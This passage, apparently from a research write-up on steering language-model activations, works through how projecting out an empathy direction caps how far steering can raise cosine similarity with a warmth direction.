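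Angle and length control might be more useful when combined with projection, since it could make a long push less damaging. But if an activation must stay perpendicular to the empathy direction, no increase in strength can raise its cosine with the warmth direction above √(1 − c²), which is 0.33 here. Ordinary steering takes a neutral activation to a cosine of 0.24 at strength 0.25, and to 0.45 at strength 0.5. Reaching 0.24 without any movement toward empathy would take a push slightly longer than the activation itself, and no push could reach 0.45.
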